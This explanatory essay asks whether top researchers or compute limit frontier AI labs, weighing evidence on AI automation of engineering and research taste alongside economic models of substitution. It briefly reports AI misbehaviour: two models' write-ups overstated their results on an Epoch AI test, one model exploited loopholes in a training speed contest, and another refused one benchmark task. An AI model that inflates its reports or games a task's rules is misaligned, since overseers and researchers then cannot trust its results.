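# Researcher talent at frontier AI labs, and what departures over ethics do to a lab

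## Background: what an AI lab needs, and the argument about researchers

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and the research group Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025. These companies compete for customers, chips and researchers. The pool of researchers is small. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described a few people who can get extraordinary pay and choose among labs with different cultures, missions and resources.

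That freedom to choose is the basis of a hopeful argument. If a lab behaves unethically, the researchers it most needs will leave or stay away, and it will fall behind its rivals. If the argument holds, labs have a selfish reason to behave well. Whether it holds depends a good deal on which resources a lab needs and which are scarcest.

### What goes in and what comes out

An AI lab makes models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a question or a folder of code, into an output. Customers pay for access by subscription or by usage. Making a model takes compute, data, researchers, engineers and money.

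Compute is computing power, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. Labs use it to train models, run experiments and serve users. In a training run, the chips process a body of data and gradually adjust the model's weights so that its outputs improve by some measure. A run that tests one idea might need a few chips for an afternoon, while the run behind a flagship model can occupy a large cluster for weeks or months.

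Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only around a tenth of it went on the final training runs for released models. The rest, which includes rehearsals for big runs ("derisking runs"), went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it means that somebody had to decide which experiments to run with billions of dollars' worth of compute.

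For data, labs now use text from the internet and also build practice environments, which are scored, simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the labs' job openings in early March 2026 and found Anthropic hiring for a team that builds these environments and manages the outside firms that supply them.

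### One improvement, from idea to product

Suppose a researcher has an idea for improving attention, the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the words before it. Standard attention compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. "Sparse" attention skips most of them, and she thinks she has a better rule for choosing which to skip.

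A researcher first has to decide that an idea deserves a month of her time, and the lab's chips, more than the other ideas on her list. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and found that such high-level planning takes relatively little of their time but is crucial to a project's productivity. Next she designs the experiment, choosing how big the test model should be, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success. The code may then be written by her, by a colleague, or, very often now, by a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself. Other people build the tools they all use, and labs recruit for that work separately, as in Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools*.

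A person or a program has to monitor the small run, because runs fail for mundane reasons, such as a chip dying or a bug corrupting the data. Afterwards, the researcher has to interpret the results. If the new model matches the old one at a lower cost, she has to check whether the saving is real or whether she just tuned the new model more carefully. Many tricks that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so the idea goes through a series of increasingly large and expensive runs, and someone may drop it at any step.

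If the change survives, it joins the core training run along with other teams' changes, some of which may interfere with it. Much of the work at this stage is large-scale engineering, such as spreading the job over thousands of chips and restarting it after failures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same sequence for the company's own work and warns that a failure at any step "can constrain the entire loop".

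More training then teaches the raw model to follow instructions, and testers look for dangerous behaviour. Labs also have to add fixes for safety problems at this stage. MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reports that a fix must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at tasks such as coding, and that the work requires senior software engineers, whom labs mostly find among their existing staff.

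Product engineers then build the model into a chat app or a coding tool, other engineers keep the servers up, and salespeople find the customers. This end of the business is bigger than outsiders might guess. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI when Denain and Hutcheson looked, against 12% and 7% for research. (Vacancies show whom a company wants next, which may differ a lot from whom it already employs.)

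### Who counts as a researcher

Labs deliberately leave the line between research and engineering vague. Anthropic told applicants on an earlier careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, that the boundary between the two "has dissolved" with large models, and that both kinds of hire share the title Member of Technical Staff. It still tells them on a newer page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that engineers do lots of research, researchers do lots of engineering, and all its papers have engineers as authors. One Anthropic vacancy, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, carries both titles, and the duties include making the cluster more reliable for big jobs.

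OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. So a headline about a lab losing ten researchers could refer to people who choose the lab's experiments, people who keep its chips running, or a mix of both.

The distinction is only partly blurred. Anthropic also wrote that its applicants' experience clusters strongly at two extremes, and that it had designed its interviews accordingly. MATS Research described safety research and production work at frontier companies as distinct roles.

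Most technical staff do some research and some engineering, so it makes more sense to sort the tasks than the people. AI could take over half of a person's work without changing their job title. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into six kinds of task: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. (O*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs down into tasks.) Research here means deciding what to work on, the inventive part of designing, and analysing the results. It draws on research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying and what their results mean. Engineering means building and running the code, infrastructure and training jobs that carry out a chosen idea. Communication is part of both.

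### What a binding constraint is

The binding constraint is the input that would raise output most per extra dollar spent on it. If a small extra amount Δx of an input raises output by ΔY, and each unit of the input costs p, the binding constraint is the input with the largest ΔY / (p × Δx). This definition identifies which limit to loosen first. Textbooks often use the term more broadly, for any limit whose loosening would help at all, so several limits can bind at once.

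A hypothetical lab spends $100 million a month on compute, enough for 100 experiments at $1 million each. It also pays 20 researchers $1 million a month each, so it spends five times as much on compute as on researchers. One experiment in ten yields an improvement. The table shows what happens if each researcher can design and interpret four experiments a month, and if AI agents raise that to eight.

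| | Four experiments per researcher | Eight experiments per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments the researchers can handle | 80 | 160 |
| Experiments the chips can run | 100 | 100 |
| Improvements per month | 8 | 10 |
| Gain from $1 million more compute | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gain from one more researcher, also $1 million | 0.4 | 0 |

If each researcher has four experiments to run, some chips sit idle. More compute wouldn't lead to more experiments, but another researcher would add four, so researchers are the binding constraint even though compute is by far the most expensive input. If each researcher has eight experiments to run, the lab spends the same amount, but compute becomes the binding constraint because another researcher would only lengthen the queue for chips.

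Even when another ordinary researcher would not help, one with better judgement could, by picking better experiments. Suppose a star costs $20 million a month and raises the success rate from 10 in 100 experiments to 13 in 100. That is three extra improvements, or 0.15 per million dollars, which beats the 0.1 from buying chips. If the star raises the rate only to 11, the figure is 0.05 and the lab should buy chips. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) similarly argues that deep intuition about which experiments to run is worth a lot, because labs are short of compute and can run only so many. A shortage of compute and a shortage of good judgement can therefore make each other worse, and whether a lab should spend on researchers or compute depends on how much improvement each brings per dollar.

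An input is binding if a lab could do more with more of it. An input can be expensive, rare or important without being binding. The table covers expensive inputs. Lawyers who can negotiate a giant data centre lease may be very rare, but a lab with enough of them gains nothing from one more. Electricity is essential, but extra power is useless to a lab whose chips all have enough.

There is also reason to doubt that any one input stays the bottleneck for long. A lab that could buy everything instantly would keep moving money to whichever input helped most per dollar, until the returns evened out. Returns stay uneven only where spending takes time to have an effect, as with chips that take years to order and install, or skills that take years to learn. Cash alone doesn't remove these delays. In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*,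 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, but had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute and would need more.

### The argument in six premises

The two halves of the argument come from different people. The first comes from people who study automation. In MATS Research's interviews, for instance, organisations expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, comes close to the second half: very few people can push the frontier forward, losing staff is "potentially fatal" for a lab, and some of them leave over values. The full argument runs as follows.

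1. **AI is automating engineering.** Scores on coding tests can't establish this by themselves, because engineering also includes nursing a cluster through a long run and finding one's way around millions of lines of other people's code. Records of real work inside labs would be better evidence, especially if they showed how often a person had to step in.

2. **AI is automating research taste more slowly.** The test is to give the same systems both kinds of work and to repeat the comparison as models improve. A gap at one moment isn't enough. It has to stay open long enough for a lab's hiring and firing to matter.

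3. **So top researchers, rather than compute, limit progress.** Despite the "so", this doesn't follow from the first two premises. Cheap engineering lets each researcher run more experiments, and that can tip a lab into running out of chips, as it did in the table. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, but adds that compute "may become more important over time". What would help is evidence of how research output changes when a lab gets more of one input and not of the other.

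4. **A few researchers are much better than the rest.** Pay is the obvious thing to look at and it can mislead, since markets sometimes turn small differences in ability into large differences in salary. One would want to compare what people achieve with similar chips and similar colleagues.

5. **Enough of them will leave, or refuse to join, over ethics.** An ethical departure is a resignation or dismissal in which a dispute over safety, harm or the use of the technology was a main stated or documented cause. Counting these is possible, if messy. People who never applied leave almost no trace, though, and a fair count would also include anyone whom the same conduct attracted.

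6. **Their loss lowers lab performance,** meaning the capability of its models, the pace of its releases and its revenue. The right comparison is with the same lab had they stayed, which nobody can observe, so the evidence has to come from similar labs or from other industries. Much depends on replaceability, that is, on how much of a leaver's contribution the next hire supplies and how soon. Even the Brookings commentary concedes that others will take the leavers' places, "often with similar ideas".

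The conclusion is that a lab loses its position if it behaves unethically. Position is relative, so this follows only if departures hurt that lab more than its competitors, which the six premises don't state. Researchers who move to a rival weaken their old lab and strengthen the rival. But if researchers leave the industry altogether, and every lab loses them at the same rate, no lab falls behind.

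A weaker version of the argument can hold without the third premise. Even if compute is what mainly limits a lab, losing the people who decide how to use it could still do damage, though less than the full argument implies.

None of this covers a lab's safety performance, meaning how well it prevents its models from doing harm. Safety performance could fall while capability and revenue keep rising, because the people who resign over safety may well be the ones who were working on it.

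## Which parts of AI research machines now do

The first two premises are that AI is taking over engineering and that it is taking over research taste more slowly. Evidence for the first is strong, but evidence for the second conflicts, partly because different tests measure different parts of taste.

### Taste, coding skill, experience and luck

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing problems from the other parts of research taste, which are designing experiments and interpreting results. A researcher can be excellent at designing experiments for an assigned problem but poor at choosing problems.

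Coding skill is fairly easy to separate from taste, since a brilliant programmer can spend a year building fast, clean versions of ideas that were never going to work. Experience is harder to separate because people usually acquire taste through it. But experience also gives people knowledge, such as that a colleague tried the same trick three years ago and it failed on large models. A newcomer or an AI could look that up if the lab kept good records. If two people know the same facts and one of them consistently chooses better experiments, that person has better taste.

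A few successes don't show that a researcher has good taste, because they may be luck. If 100 researchers with identical taste each try five ideas, and every idea has a one in ten chance of working, about eight of them will have two or more successes, and more likely than not at least one will have three. The lab may well mistake that person's luck for exceptional taste. Telling the two apart requires many choices, all made before anyone knows the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most earlier tests of research judgement worked backwards, by ranking finished papers or checking whether a model's ideas resembled papers that later became influential.

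### Why cheap engineering makes judgement scarce

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 70 of engineering and 30 of research judgement, and AI makes the engineering 10 times faster. The engineering now takes 7 days and the whole project 37, so it runs 2.7 times faster. Judgement has grown from 30% of the time to 30/37, or 81%. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole speeds up by

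1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Even if the engineering took no time, the 30 days of judgement would remain, so the project could run at most 3.3 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from inside the company, where human code review became a new bottleneck once AI was producing far more code.

A lab might also pay more for judgement after automation, because faster decisions then save a larger share of a project's time. A researcher who makes equally good decisions in half the time saves 15 days out of 100 before automation and 15 out of 37 afterwards. Doubling the speed of the engineering again would save only three and a half days.

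All this depends on the second premise. If AI makes judgement 10 times faster as well, the project takes 10 days and judgement again takes up 30% of the time. The 70/30 split is invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that more engineering can't replace judgement. In practice a lab can skip some of the judging and try 20 ideas instead of the best two. How far that works depends on how easily one input replaces another (the elasticity of substitution), and testing the extra ideas uses a lot of chips.

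### How much of the engineering AI does

As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it counts lines, not quality. In March, the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic suspects this estimate is somewhat high too.

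OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort, measured by running time, for every working day of human effort.

An agent can run all day and write a lot of code without finishing anything useful, so in November 2026 OpenAI followed up with *The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

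The differences between types of task were larger. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both jobs are engineering, so AI is automating some kinds of engineering much faster than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which is correct but may make the result sound worse than it is. An agent that writes the whole program but needs one correction has failed by this measure, but it may still have saved someone a day of work. Such corrections were common earlier in the year, when OpenAI counted at least one in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

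OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff, EconoTimes reports. The question was hypothetical, but the size of the answer suggests that researchers find the agents useful.

Evaluators outside the labs see the same trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is best known for measuring their "time horizons". As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take an expert 27 hours, though the model itself may not work for that long.

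*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models in November at 27 hours, meaning they could complete tasks that take a person about that long. The estimate comes from a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who tried them.

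These horizons are imprecise. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the other 26. METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March she already considered that much too conservative.

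METR also studied people working with AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them one of two versions of Claude. Those with the newer version, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. That 1.8-fold gain came entirely from switching to a better model, and nobody in the comparison worked without AI.

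The first premise therefore holds, although some important engineering still needs people. That doesn't settle whether machines have taste. For example, Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success in advance, so Claude never had to decide whether the program was worth speeding up.

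### Tests of taste, and why they disagree

The best result for AI comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who split each job between two agents to separate judgement from coding. The model under test, the "Researcher", describes experiments in words and never sees any code. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and protecting models against hostile prompts, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas, from organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These participants used the same coding agent and had no AI advice. At least two people tried each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

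The main measure compares how much chip time the model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. It refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the result. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

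Models have rapidly become quicker at reaching an expert's result but have improved much more slowly at getting beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the quality of the final result, measured against the expert's and ignoring chip time, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. They also note that they made their tasks easy to check, with quick feedback, so their results may overstate how well AI would do at slower and vaguer research.

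Anthropic tested models' research judgement against that of its own researchers. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models everything up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

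However, Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. In a session made up only of these two kinds of moments, a model with those success rates would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's moves were bad, and few people who work at a frontier lab can choose badly that often.

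Models did badly on other tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't. The paper describes an Epoch AI test in which models must invent a training method as good as a recent human one they haven't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their results aren't comparable because they already had information about the human method.

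Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team led from Princeton, gave agents even more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data in tables has changed, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

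The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem they met except one bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But both papers were clear failures as research. The graders gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

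Both graders said the agents' starting ideas resembled the human teams' first ideas. The problems began when the agents tested them. They tried their most ambitious ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, got weak results, and gave up on them within ten hours. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, which raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

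Two papers is a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. None of this is likely to explain scores this low. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar finding from METR. In one task from METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful.

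These results are compatible because the tests gave the models different information. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and a numerical score, which always showed whether the last experiment had helped. Kirgis and colleagues supplied only a question, so their agents had to decide what would count as an answer, whether a bad result meant a bad idea or just a bad experiment, and when to start again. A model, like a graduate student, can be good at the first kind of work and poor at the second.

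The human standards also differed. TasteVal compared the model with the best of a few experts who had 40 hours of chip time. Kirgis and colleagues' test compared it with months of work by a research team. Epoch AI's standard was a human method that had worked, and presumably plenty of human researchers would also have failed to match it. This matters because the argument about departures concerns a lab's best researchers, and beating a good expert on a five-day task doesn't show that a model could replace one of them.

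TasteVal's winner, Opus 5.5, is also newer than the systems Kirgis and colleagues used, so progress may explain part of the disagreement. But the METR designs failed in November, so newer models don't seem to have closed the gap.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that labs improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which models practice on scored tasks. According to Newsroom America's article, this works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Both problems arise in choosing a new research direction.

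### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to offer one explanation of why anyone still pays researchers to improve AI systems if agents can already do it by themselves. The model treats possible improvements as apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them slowly, while an agent picks faster and more cheaply but only up to a certain height.

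Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. The lab spends x_H on humans and x_A on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples per dollar. Then

apples left = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Spending on either humans or agents shrinks the first term, the low apples, but only spending on humans shrinks the second, the high apples.

In an invented example, agents can reach 60% of the apples (λ = 0.6) and find them ten times as fast per dollar as humans do (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1, with spending in millions of dollars). The table shows the share of apples the lab picks.

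| Total spending | Agents only | Humans only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6 million | 56% | 23% | 56% |
| $5.2 million | 60% | 41% | 66% |
| $20 million | 60% | 86% | 92% |

Agents start far ahead of humans working alone, picking 56% of the apples with their first $2.6 million. Their second $2.6 million adds only 4%, because hardly any low apples are left. The humans catch up at about $9 million and pick more from then on.

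The best plan is to spend on agents first, until another dollar on agents picks no more apples than another dollar on humans. Setting the two returns equal gives the switching point,

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln( λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) · r_H) )

which is $2.6 million in this example. Every further dollar goes to humans. So even a lab with very good agents keeps needing people, and needs them for the hard improvements. When a better agent arrives, λ rises, a new band of apples comes within reach, and the lab gets another quick jump followed by another slowdown.

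In early 2026, AI agents were making small improvements to how models are trained. Cunningham and Shetty discuss a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2, an old and small language model, as quickly as possible. Humans contributed some deep ideas, including Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's weights) that cut training time by 21% and that other AI developers have since adopted for much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, using standard tricks such as replacing slow loops with faster library functions. In a separate experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of around 11%. Karpathy called the gains real but not yet groundbreaking research.

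The model also helps explain why tests of research taste conflict. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch, so all the easy improvements were still available, and an agent that finds those quickly should do very well. Epoch AI asked for one particular hard improvement. If agents' speed has recently increased more than their ability to find hard improvements, one would expect roughly what TasteVal found, with chip-time efficiency rising quickly and final scores rising slowly.

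It is less clear how fast the range of research tasks that machines can do is growing. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a similar speed contest with an image-recognition model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly made shallow changes, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. Fable was also good at exploiting loopholes in the rules. The AI company Prime Intellect, however, tested agents without internet access and found that the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and read noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones.

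The model leaves out three things that Cunningham and Shetty mention. People can aim for the high apples and skip the low ones, agents also make humans faster, and each human discovery may create new low apples for agents to pick. Cunningham and Shetty also say that agents would keep improving without human help if each doubling of their time horizon let them improve the next generation by more than one doubling. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' current reach, which is unknown.

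### How long the gap may last

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning, and people still set the priorities.

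The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress a lot. Before the update, even the author with the shortest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. If they are right, the second premise will stop being true in about a year.

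AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, according to the evaluation group METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw nothing that would stop it from continuing. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

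Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A lab can double its speed without automating any taste. In the project with 70 days of engineering and 30 of judgement, making the engineering three and a half times faster cuts it to 20 days, which halves the total from 100 days to 50. AI that replaces the best researchers would have to automate the 30 days of judgement too, and a doubling of speed isn't evidence that this has begun. The acceleration could also be a run of quick jumps of the kind the apple-picking model predicts.

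Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that more computing power and data can't give AI whatever separates a great researcher from a competent one. It considers such a stall unlikely, though, and notes that AI once failed at other soft skills, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and then became good at them. People who predicted a stall have recently tended to be wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

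Taste may also matter less than the argument assumes. Anthropic says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. If so, a lab with mediocre taste and many agents could still make a lot of progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research, the kind their agents failed at.

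For now, the second premise looks true of choosing problems and knowing when to abandon an approach, but it is already doubtful for designing experiments on a problem someone else has defined. The people whose departure could hurt a lab are therefore mainly those who set research directions, a smaller group than researchers as a whole. Their bargaining power may also be short-lived. A lab that expects to have an automated researcher by March 2028 would have to work without the people who quit today for only about fifteen months, and it may decide that it can wait.

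## Researchers or computing power: which holds a lab back

The third premise is that top researchers, rather than compute, limit progress. Whether this is true depends a good deal on how well a lab can substitute one for the other.

### How far people can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that a lab can use less computing power if it puts extra labour into designing experiments more carefully and trying ideas on small models first. Sceptics reply that the lab eventually has to test its ideas in a large run, and that no amount of thought can replace that test.

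Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A lab that keeps its costs as low as possible will then use about σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, people and chips mostly replace each other. If it is below 1, they mostly need each other. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

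F = ( γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, an index of how much useful research the inputs produce together. K is the compute used for research, and L is research labour, which can come from AI agents as well as people. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. "Constant" means that σ stays the same whatever mix of inputs the lab has. Doubling both inputs doubles F. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined as written, so its limit, K^γ · L^(1−γ), is used instead. At σ = 0, F is the smaller of K and L.

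With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and one unit of each input, F is 1. The table shows what F becomes if the lab adds labour but no compute.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ, hardly matters when a lab slightly expands its staff, unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal when agents multiply the lab's labour tenfold. If σ is 0.5, that tenfold increase doesn't even double the lab's research effort, and almost all further gains have to come from more chips.

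### Estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from a total of 27 annual observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They couldn't observe research effort, so they worked from prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and they measured how much labs increased their compute per employee in response. The result implies a σ of 2.58. At that value, doubling the price of labour relative to compute would lead a lab to use six times as much compute per employee.

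Whitfill and Wu's second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute, because a test that was big in 2016 would be tiny next to a current model. They divided each lab's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. This time they estimated σ at about −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

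The same purchases can produce both answers, depending on whether they are measured in computation or in experiments. Suppose wages stay flat while the price of computation halves and frontier models come to need four times as much of it. A lab keeps its staff constant and buys four times as much research compute. This looks like easy substitution (σ = 2) when measured in computation, because the lab bought far more of it as it got cheaper. But each experiment now needs four times the computation at half the price, so it costs twice as much, and the lab still runs the same number. It behaved as if nothing could replace experiments, so σ = 0 when they are the unit of measurement.

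Which measure is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small runs. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two measures. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed enormously. The high estimate is also fragile, because it drops to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards and falls below 1, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. The low estimate never rises above 0.13 in their checks, though it falls to an absurd −0.77 in the data from 2020 onwards.

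Whitfill and Wu also admit several weaknesses in the data. Their headcounts mix researchers with operations and product staff, which is harmless only if the mix never changed. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI that year, about a tenth for final training runs, points the other way. A wrong ratio would do little harm to the estimates if it was constant, but a change over the decade could ruin the second estimate, because holding the ratio constant amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They also treated all labour as equal in quality.

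*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, but using AI agents as the labour would make it cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

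### Bottlenecks in other kinds of research

Research in other fields gives some reason to expect a low σ. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models research as a large set of tasks combined by the same kind of formula. His bottleneck parameter θ equals (σ − 1)/σ, so θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5. Amdahl's law, which capped the speed-up from automated engineering in the earlier example, also corresponds to θ = −1.

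Suppose that θ is −1, that machines account for a third of research spending, and that they become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Progress would become only 2.25 times as fast, because the remaining human tasks would limit it. Removing the delay from machine tasks gives a factor of 1.5, and spending the money saved on people gives another factor of 1.5. If infinitely good machines also took over a quarter of the human tasks, the limit would rise to 4 times the original speed, and if they took over 90%, to 225 times.

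As evidence for the value of θ, Jones cites his and Ahmadpoor's study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It found that θ was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

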